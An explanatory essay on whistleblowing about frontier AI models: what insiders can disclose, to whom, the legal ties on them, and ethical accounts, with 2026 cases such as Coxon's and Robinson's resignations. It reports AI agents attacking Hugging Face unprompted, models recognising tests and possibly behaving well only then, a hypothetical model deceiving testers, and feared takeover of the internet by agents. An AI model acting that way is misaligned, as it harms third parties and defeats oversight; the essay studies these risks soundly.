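# Whistleblowing about advanced AI models: insiders, leaked code and the effects on safety governance

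## What an insider can disclose about an AI model, and to whom

An insider blows the whistle on an AI model by disclosing wrongdoing or danger so that someone can act on it. Insiders are current or former employees, contractors or partners with non-public access to a company's models, code or documents. Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable models. These companies test their models, and often use them internally, before release, so their staff are usually the first who could notice a danger.

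Outsiders learn much less than insiders. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public hears about their safety incidents. Regulators learn a little more. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to send quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the law does not specify what companies must reveal about the models themselves. An insider who wants to fill this gap must decide what to disclose and to whom, and telling someone that a model is dangerous is very different from giving them the model.

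### What a proprietary model consists of

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists datasets, code and weights as the three main components of a model. A commercial product also includes ordinary software, and the company behind it produces test results and paperwork.

The weights are the numbers that a company adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists what each component lets a person do, and its entry for weights begins with "alone, nothing". A recipient also needs the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. Anyone who has both, along with suitable hardware, can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) with very little computing power, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

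Training code defines the architecture and the procedure that sets the weights. Someone who has it can rebuild the model and train it, but only with their own data and computing power, and a frontier model requires a great deal of both. Training code is therefore most useful to a rival company. A safety researcher could check it for flaws in method but could not use it to see what the finished model does.

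The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it." Someone who obtains harness code learns how the company manages an agent and can use the code with a different model, but does not get the original model. The code can still matter for safety. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that a harness update can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour, for instance by changing which tools it can use, while the model stays the same. Someone reading the code might therefore find a danger that comes from the harness without having access to the model's weights.

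The system prompt, which the harness supplies, is the set of standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's request. It is plain text, short enough to paste into an e-mail, and a recipient can see from it what the company told the model to do. A few lines in a system prompt can cause a lot of harm. *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case summaries from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, describes how a "rogue employee" at xAI edited the system prompt of the chatbot Grok in May 2025 to promote a conspiracy theory about white genocide.

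Evaluation results record what a model did when tested, for example whether it could carry out a cyberattack. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats them as separate from the test's code and data, so a person can disclose a score without disclosing the questions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) classes published results among the components that help outsiders analyse risk, apart from those that give access to the model or help to replicate it. A whistleblower can therefore offer a bad result as evidence of danger, usually without giving the recipient any new means of causing harm.

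Internal safety documents include policies, incident reports, risk assessments and descriptions of safeguards, and only some are harmless to publish. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. They propose publishing high-level summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

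A written result is limited as a warning because the recipient cannot rerun the test without access to the model. A tester can have access without receiving a copy. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI, which let government testers at the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI work with non-public versions of the classifiers that help to block misuse. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

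### Who can receive a disclosure

A manager or board can fix a model or delay its release while keeping secrets inside the company. An authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, can investigate and often compel a company to produce documents. Legislators can hold hearings and write laws. An independent outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, can test a model or investigate an incident if the company gives it access. A journalist can check a story and shield its source. Disclosure to the public reaches everyone at once, including people who would misuse the information.

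AIWI finds that most of its named whistleblowers first raised their concerns internally, and that most of those cases then went to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist with long experience of such sources, describes the press as an "absolute last resort" for them. In most of AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases, however, the press was the main route to the public record. This difference may be partly because AIWI builds its cases from public information, so it would miss any concern that a manager or a regulator settled quietly.

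The grid below arranges cases by part of the model and by recipient. Most of the cases come from AIWI. The e-mails to OpenAI's executives come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), METR's audit of OpenAI from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and METR's tests at Anthropic from Charnock and colleagues. A dash marks a combination for which these sources give no clear example.

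| | Manager or board | Authority | Legislator | Outside evaluator | Journalist | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | – | – | – | – | – | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 (leak by an outside licensee) |
| **Training code** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Harness** | – | – | – | – | – | Claude Code, 2026 (accident) |
| **System prompt** | – | – | – | – | xAI staff on Grok's instructions, 2025 | – |
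| **Evaluation results** | Shane Jones on Microsoft's image generator, 2024 | Jones again, after Microsoft | – | METR's tests of Anthropic's internal monitoring, 2026 (authorised) | People who knew OpenAI's testing, to the *Financial Times*, 2025 | Timnit Gebru on risks of language models, Google, 2020 (research findings) |
| **Safety documents and practices** | Two OpenAI employees' e-mails on security | Lukasz Krupski on Tesla's Autopilot, from 2021 | Frances Haugen's Facebook documents and testimony | METR's audit of an OpenAI incident, 2026 (authorised) | Meta's chatbot policy, to Reuters, 2025 | *Right to Warn* letter, 2024 |

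Nearly all the whistleblowing falls in the bottom two rows. In the Meta case, which is typical, an anonymous employee disclosed a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". AIWI records that Meta confirmed the document and revised it. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources for the claim that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. These stories contain alarming information about the companies, but nothing that would let a reader run their models.

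Haugen's case is older and concerns a social network's algorithms, but it shows how an insider's disclosures to legislators can influence legislation. AIWI credits her testimony, and the internal documents behind it, with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Leaks, thefts and accidents

A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential material, whatever the motive. Leaking and whistleblowing overlap, and Meta's anonymous employee did both, but an engineer who e-mails an executive about a security flaw blows the whistle without leaking anything.

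Some people take secrets for gain, and two allegations against former OpenAI employees do not resemble warnings. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*. Apple denies the allegation and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). Separately, federal prosecutors accuse a former engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

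Insiders can also expose information about AI models without intending to. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that an xAI employee had left a private key on GitHub for two months. Anyone with the key could have queried private models apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X, but the key did not expose the models' weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had exposed about 500,000 lines of Claude Code, which the company attributed to human error. That exposure did not include model weights either. LLaMA's weights did leak, but through an outside licensee and without a safety warning.

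At the other end, some people leave and say why without revealing any secret. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon did this when he resigned from Anthropic. Such a statement is not a leak, but it can be whistleblowing if it warns of a danger.

Real cases can be hard to classify because the company and the insider may disagree about what the company had authorised. When OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information. One of them replied that talking to METR had been his job.

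### Contracts, equity and trade secrets

Several legal and financial ties constrain insiders who are considering speaking out. The most common is the non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. Companies have ordinary reasons to want these agreements, but a broad one can also forbid warnings. Transformer reports that insiders complained in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles at Cambridge Analytica, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability under a non-disclosure agreement.

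A non-disparagement agreement goes further in one respect, because it forbids criticism of the company even when the critic uses only public facts. A former employee who has signed one can therefore breach it without revealing a secret.

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares or similar units, which are "vested" once the employee has earned them. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's staff held profit-sharing units, which the company expected to turn into ordinary shares. If a company can cancel vested equity when someone refuses to sign, employees have a strong financial reason to accept these contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he risked losing nearly $2 million.

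A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unlike the two agreements, trade secret law can bind people who never signed anything. Weights and training code are clear examples. Evaluation results are harder to classify, since the same document may contain both evidence of a danger and information useful to competitors. Charnock and colleagues note, for instance, that details about internal models could reveal a new training run well before release. Anyone who proposes to warn the public "without trade secrets" has to decide which parts of such documents are trade secrets.

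A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the company from retaliating against the person who made it, whether by firing them, cutting their pay or equity, suing them or otherwise harming them. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, US states with such laws typically protect reports of an illegal act, as in California, or of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, as in New York. LawAI supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" from AI even if the company has broken no law.

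### No insider is known to have published a frontier model as a warning

No insider is publicly known to have released a frontier model's weights or code to warn people about the model. The best evidence comes from AIWI's search for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies, which identified more than 70. AIWI had published 22 of them by March 2026, six with named people and sixteen anonymous, and none of the 22 involves such a release. The disclosures reported later in 2026, including the e-mails at OpenAI and those from Mills's two dozen sources, also consist of words and documents.

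This isn't proof, because most of AIWI's 70 cases remain unpublished and a person who released weights anonymously might never explain why. Still, I would expect such a release to be noticed, since people would download and run the model, and its owner would try to have the copies taken down.

The closest case to an exception comes from China. In 2025 a self-described Huawei employee alleged in a long GitHub post that a team there had taken weights from competitors' models, first Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, and passed off the results as its own work. The employee did not publish a model. Huawei itself had already released the weights of one of the models in question, and an outside group called HonestAGI had compared them with Qwen's and found a correlation of 0.927, where similar models usually do not exceed 0.7. Those weights helped outsiders test part of the allegation, but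 the alleged wrong was copying, not a safety risk.

Predictions about the effects of a deliberate release therefore have to rely on leaks that happened for other reasons and on models that companies chose to publish.

### Three positions

The narrowest view is that insiders should disclose only what company procedures allow, and only to managers, boards and evaluators the company has approved. A second view is that they should also be able to warn authorities and the public, provided they don't reveal trade secrets. A third is that some dangers justify publishing the model's code or weights. People who hold these views disagree partly about law, including whether it should protect insiders who give a warning when nobody has broken a rule. They also disagree about the facts of whether internal channels work, how much leaked code and weights help competitors and criminals, and whether regulators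 and companies change what they do after a disclosure.

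## The case for keeping disclosure within company procedures

On the narrowest view, the company should decide whether an employee's concern goes any further. The case for this is strongest if AI models are dangerous, because a mistaken disclosure could then put a dangerous tool in many hands. According to Transformer, executives are also right to fear that staff will release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing" and that their companies will become unmanageable.

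### Stolen or published weights cannot be recalled

Corrections and court orders can limit the harm from a false news story or a stolen design, but they help little once strangers have copied a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can use the model without the monitoring and account bans that the company applies to its customers, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Security researchers count employees among the threats to model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an influential report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should stop insiders and criminal syndicates. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth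 should stop those states' top-priority operations. A company at the second level could keep out most hackers and still lose its weights to a determined employee. To protect against insiders, the report advises companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and run programmes to detect insider threats.

Companies and lawmakers have since built on this work. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its safety framework to recommend security levels, drawn from RAND's, for models that reach certain danger thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, signatories should set security goals that cover insider threats. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company.

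Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model weights. But days earlier it had narrowed the standard to exclude threats from "sophisticated insiders", roughly those who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. A company that does not promise to stop such people relies partly on their loyalty and judgement, so it has good reason to want a firm norm against taking weights, whatever the motive.

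All this is a strong argument against publishing weights, but it barely applies to most whistleblowing. Nearly all known safety disclosures consist of statements and documents, and a regulator can act on a test result or an incident report without having the model. Descriptions of safeguards are sensitive, which is a reason to choose the recipient carefully.

Good security can also depend on employees speaking up. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI ignored two employees who e-mailed executives about weak security. If managers leave model weights poorly guarded, employees do not make them safer by telling nobody else.

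### Secrecy pays for research

Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company recovers the cost by selling something its rivals lack. A rival that obtained the weights without paying for training could charge less, and investors might then hesitate to fund the next model. Safety research would suffer too, because much of it needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which few organisations outside these companies can afford.

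Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that poor security at American AI companies was letting China obtain their most important secrets. He thought a comfortable lead would allow American developers to slow down when safety required it, and that theft would take away that option.

A company's lead over its competitors only helps safety if the company uses it for safety work. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, fear of losing a lead can itself lead a company to skip safety work.

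The argument from investment also justifies some secrets much better than others. Weights, training methods and product plans are valuable to competitors. A rival gains little from learning that OpenAI shortened its safety tests, but the news could drive away customers or attract regulators. The company therefore has a financial motive to hide its failures as well as its inventions, and if it controls every disclosure channel, outsiders cannot tell which it is hiding. This is the most serious objection to the narrowest view, because it applies even to a company whose other reasons for secrecy are good.

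Employees can limit a company's control over disclosure without disclosing anything themselves. In 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. The newsletter Obsolete suggests that OpenAI was relatively open about the attack because AI researchers are scarce and hiding it would have turned the company's own staff against it. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of OpenAI's motives with no inside testimony to support it.

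### Colleagues need to speak candidly

Safety work requires people to admit mistakes, raise half-formed worries and write down how a system might fail. If they expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they will write less down, and managers will invite fewer people to meetings. Safety staff could be among the first left out, since managers may think they are the most likely to talk. A company will also hesitate to show an unreleased system to an outside evaluator who might publish the details. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers the case of three safety staff whom OpenAI accused of this kind of disclosure and dismissed.

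Aviation offers some support for the idea that people report more when they are protected. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report errors and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has received more than a million reports.

But those reports go outside the airline to NASA, which is independent of the pilots' employers and publishes the reports after removing identifying details. The pilots can be candid because NASA protects their identity, while their employers have no say over where the reports go. An AI company that cites candour as a reason to keep all disclosure internal would have to explain why a similar outside body could not work for its staff.

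Employees also stay quiet if they distrust their managers. Transformer points out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. AIWI founder Karl Koch argues in the same article that good internal channels catch problems early and improve loyalty. Almost all the whistleblowers the article's author has dealt with tried an official channel without success before going to the press or legislators. If employees at AI companies behave the same way, those companies could prevent many leaks by handling internal reports properly.

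### One employee sees part of the evidence

Because work at a frontier AI company is divided among many teams, an engineer who sees an alarming test result may not know that the test was faulty or that another team has since added a safeguard. If the engineer goes public, the company may be unable to correct the mistake without revealing more secrets. The chance that someone will disclose in error grows with the number of employees who could each decide to do so.

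Coxon's resignation supports this argument but also shows its limits. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Yet he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Anyone who took his post as an eyewitness account of misconduct at Anthropic would have misread it.

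Colleagues who knew more than Coxon about Anthropic's safety work supported him. Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. He did not accept everything Coxon wrote, so paddo goes a little too far in concluding that the two men never disagreed about the facts. But their main disagreement was about what a company should do when its own leaders think its work could be catastrophic.

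An employee does not need to see every team's test results to take part in that disagreement. An internal report would not have achieved much either, because Amodei already largely believed what it would have contained. Internal procedures are most useful when managers do not know about a problem. If managers know about a risk and have decided to accept it, an employee who disagrees has to look outside the company for someone who could change the decision.

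The worry about partial knowledge is more serious for narrower technical claims, so it makes sense for someone with wider access to check them before the public hears them. A regulator that can demand documents or an outside evaluator with enough access could do this. A company that forbids its staff to approach either makes the problem worse, because an employee who doesn't trust the managers must then choose between staying silent and publishing an incomplete picture.

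### The charge that a disclosure serves a campaign

Some critics suspect that warnings from insiders are part of an organised political effort. Within days, Coxon's posts had drawn this charge and reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer called the thread the start of a "very sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer found that accounts of people who fear extinction from AI had promoted the posts in the first minutes. He also traced money for such people to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have both invested in Anthropic, and thought it suspicious that a strict AI bill appeared at about the same time. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, agreed and called the affair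 a "psy op".

A related theory is that Anthropic and OpenAI want the public to be afraid, since fear leads to regulation that large companies can afford and newcomers cannot. This theory is hard to reconcile with Thayer's version. Regulation that destroyed the industry would also destroy the value of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon interpreted what he saw through beliefs he already held. Goertzel reports that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, though he calls the exact figure "online gossip". He argues that before Coxon worked on a frontier model, he already belonged to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI an existential threat. Those earlier beliefs are a fair reason to read Coxon's interpretations with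 care. But Goertzel also accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, and people who already worry about a danger are often the ones who seek jobs where they can study it.

The most specific allegation came on September 24, from the online publication Pirate Wires. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, reposted its summary on a web forum. Unnamed sources had told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. One of them said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for another well-known advocate, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had previously said that he was not working with any third party, and the summary includes no other response from him. He had separately told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising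 Anthropic's valuation, because he left two months before his equity there would have vested, but this does not settle who arranged the publicity. He still held equity in OpenAI.

Obsolete replies to the general charge of fake grassroots campaigning by arguing that no such campaign could win 100 million views in a day. If one could, it argues, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a reasonable point about the original posts, but a firm could still have arranged the interviews that followed.

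If the Pirate Wires report is accurate, and the firm was already working with Coxon when he denied outside help, then he misled people. Readers would have reason to be more careful with claims that rest on his word alone, such as his descriptions of the mood inside the companies, and should not treat his interviews and Soares's as independent signs of alarm. The report would not show that his warning was false. Hubinger and Amodei endorsed much of the warning in their own names, and their statements carry the same weight whoever booked the interviews.

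Whistleblowers sometimes have professional help. Frances Haugen worked with a public relations firm when she went public about Facebook in 2021, but she had thousands of internal documents that reporters could check. Coxon published no documents, so his credibility matters more, and he would have done better to disclose any help he had.

Both sides of the wider debate about AI also pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups recruiting online content creators to warn about AI escaping human control. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies working for a group tied to an industry-funded political committee offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat.

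Companies can also use accusations about hidden backers to discourage critics. OpenAI subpoenaed the private messages about SB 53 of Nathan Calvin, who works for Encode, a small non-profit that supported the bill. Calvin told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was using its lawsuit against Musk to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them.

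## The case for warning authorities and the public without releasing secrets

Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He had worked on governance and no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models approached human ability. When he left, he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He wanted to be free to criticise the company in public, but did not want to publish its code or research. People who hold the second view want every insider to have that freedom, as long as they keep technical secrets.

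### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and not to tell others that the agreement existed, or they could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $2 million and made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

The agreement did little to protect OpenAI's technology, since departing staff had to keep its confidential information secret in any case.

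OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some signed by Altman. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit media coverage for the retreat and note that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

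Such agreements also bound many other former employees. AIWI, citing a post on the web forum LessWrong, says there were more than 500, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The small number of confirmations is weak evidence that OpenAI still held the others to their promise, because most people have no reason to announce that a contract has lapsed.

### The Right to Warn letter

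In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

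The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models and have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because many of the risks in question were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
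- It should support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third request makes an exception for trade secrets. The fourth goes further, covering confidential information without repeating the exception. But the signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a good anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

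A company usually treats a bad test result as confidential, whether or not a court would call it a trade secret. Under the letter's fourth request, an employee could eventually publish that result. The letter does not ask for the freedom to publish a model, but it also does not specify exactly how to distinguish a warning from the release of a secret.

Companies and their staff still argue about that boundary. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who left in July 2026, commented on the dismissal of three safety staff that autumn (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought it crucial to know what kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled, and OpenAI had not said enough about that.

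### De George on permission and duty

The letter is about what companies should allow. Philosophers of business ethics had already been arguing for decades about a separate question, whether an employee ought to speak. Suppose a researcher believes that an unreleased model can deceive the people who test it, but her company plans to use it internally anyway and no law forbids this. Is she permitted to go public, and is she obliged to?

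In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), Richard De George gave the standard answer to when whistleblowing is justified. The paper is about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. De George set three conditions for going public to be permissible and two more for it to be a duty.

First, the product must threaten the public with serious harm. This condition can be met even if the company has broken no law and has not released the model, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It is hard to apply because the harm is uncertain. Ford's engineers could expect some cars to burn, whereas the researcher can only say that a catastrophe might happen. A vague unease about AI would not satisfy the condition, but a substantial chance of a very large harm seems enough to meet it, as most people would agree in the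 case of a dam with a one in ten chance of bursting.

She must also tell her immediate superior about the danger and why it troubles her morally. This is easy to do, and it gives the company a chance to show her that she has misread the test.

If her superior does nothing effective, she has to exhaust the company's other procedures, going as far as the board if she can. That could take months, and the company might start using the model before she finishes. But a researcher whose chief executive already accepts the risk will get her answer quickly, and De George then permits her to go public.

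An insider has a duty to disclose only if she has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer. She may well have test results, but she cannot publish them if they contain trade secrets. She could perhaps show them to a regulator in confidence, so she may meet this condition for warning an authority but not for warning the public. But a record of a model deceiving its testers is evidence of a dangerous tendency, and the observer would still have to judge how likely serious harm was.

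Finally, she needs good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, and that the chance of success justifies the risk to herself. This condition is hard to meet when no law has been broken, because a regulator may have no power to act. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth with no assurance that OpenAI would change anything. De George would therefore permit the researcher to speak but would seldom require it. He likewise thought that Ford's engineers were not morally obliged to go public.

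### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis criticized this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He thought it treated the whistleblower as a bystander who happens to be able to prevent harm, when most whistleblowers are already involved in what they reveal. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to the official inquiry after the shuttle exploded, too late to prevent the harm.

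On Davis's theory, people have a duty to speak publicly to avoid complicity in a wrong. The duty applies to people who joined an organisation voluntarily and whose information comes from their work for it. They must also believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak publicly. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

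The researcher learned about the model through a job she chose, so those parts of the test are easy to apply. It is much harder to judge whether her company is doing something morally wrong. Jacob Coxon described AI companies as gambling with other people's lives, which is a moral accusation even if the gamble is legal. Evan Hubinger, his former colleague at Anthropic, shares his fear of extinction but thinks the company is trying its best. Two people with the same estimate of the danger can therefore disagree about whether Davis's duty applies to them.

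An insider's contribution depends on her job. Someone who trains the model contributes directly, and so might someone who writes a reassuring safety report about it. A payroll clerk contributes very little. Resigning quietly may not end an insider's complicity, since the company will go on using what she built.

An insider who has seen and understood the tests can be justified in her beliefs, but she may not find out for years whether they are true. If the model turns out to be safe and the company's conduct reasonable, then under Davis's theory she never had a duty to speak, however sensible her fear was at the time.

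### Where the two accounts disagree

Davis requires neither documents that would convince a stranger nor a good chance of success. A researcher with a well-founded belief, no documents and little hope of changing anything could have a duty to speak under Davis's account, but only permission to speak under De George's.

De George would also require some people to speak out when Davis would not. Suppose an employee in an unrelated department finds proof that a model is dangerous, cannot get the board to act and knows a regulator who would. Davis's theory gives her no duty to speak out because her work does not contribute to the wrong, although she might have other reasons to help.

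De George makes internal reporting a condition of going public. Davis does not list it, but an internal report that persuaded managers to stop the wrongdoing would remove the duty to go public, since the employee would no longer be contributing to a wrong.

De George's demand for documents works badly in AI companies. The company decides who can see its test results, so it could free most of its staff from any duty to speak by restricting access. Davis avoids this problem but relies heavily on the employee's moral judgement, which colleagues may dispute with good reason. De George's caution about evidence is sensible for a public warning about a contested technical claim, but too strict for a confidential report to a regulator that can demand the documents itself.

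Neither philosopher's conditions require anyone to publish the model. De George wants evidence of danger, and Davis would accept disclosure to a suitable representative of the public, which could be an authority or an outside evaluator.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the industry. His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

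According to paddo, he wrote that executives at the companies "express fear privately" but choose words for the press that make them sound sensible. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race because its leaders believed nobody else would act responsibly. He did not think a private company should make such a decision alone, and he suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

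Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to withstand the pressure on it, and he feared that this pressure would lead companies to compromise. Stanciuc points out that Coxon never called the work fake. He conceded that he had not seen such a compromise at Anthropic himself. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that models know when people are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts.

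His colleagues' replies gave the posts much of their credibility. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". paddo thinks these confirmations explain why the first post reached 169 million views in five days, when Jan Leike's similar message on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million. They probably helped, but people also had more reason to listen in 2026 because models from both companies had broken into real computer systems that summer.

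Within a week of the posts, Dario Amodei published a plan that accepted much of the diagnosis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also concerned about the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

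Amodei proposed three steps for slowing down: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination among governments worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had been willing to consider a ban on improving capabilities. Anthropic would also keep setting its own pace until governments or other companies agreed to limits, and Coxon had objected to that kind of private decision.

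### David Robinson's warning

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. This work showed him how a company decides what to tell the public about safety, while a pretraining researcher like Coxon sees how it makes a model more capable.

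Robinson complained more about OpenAI's culture than about any missing rule. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

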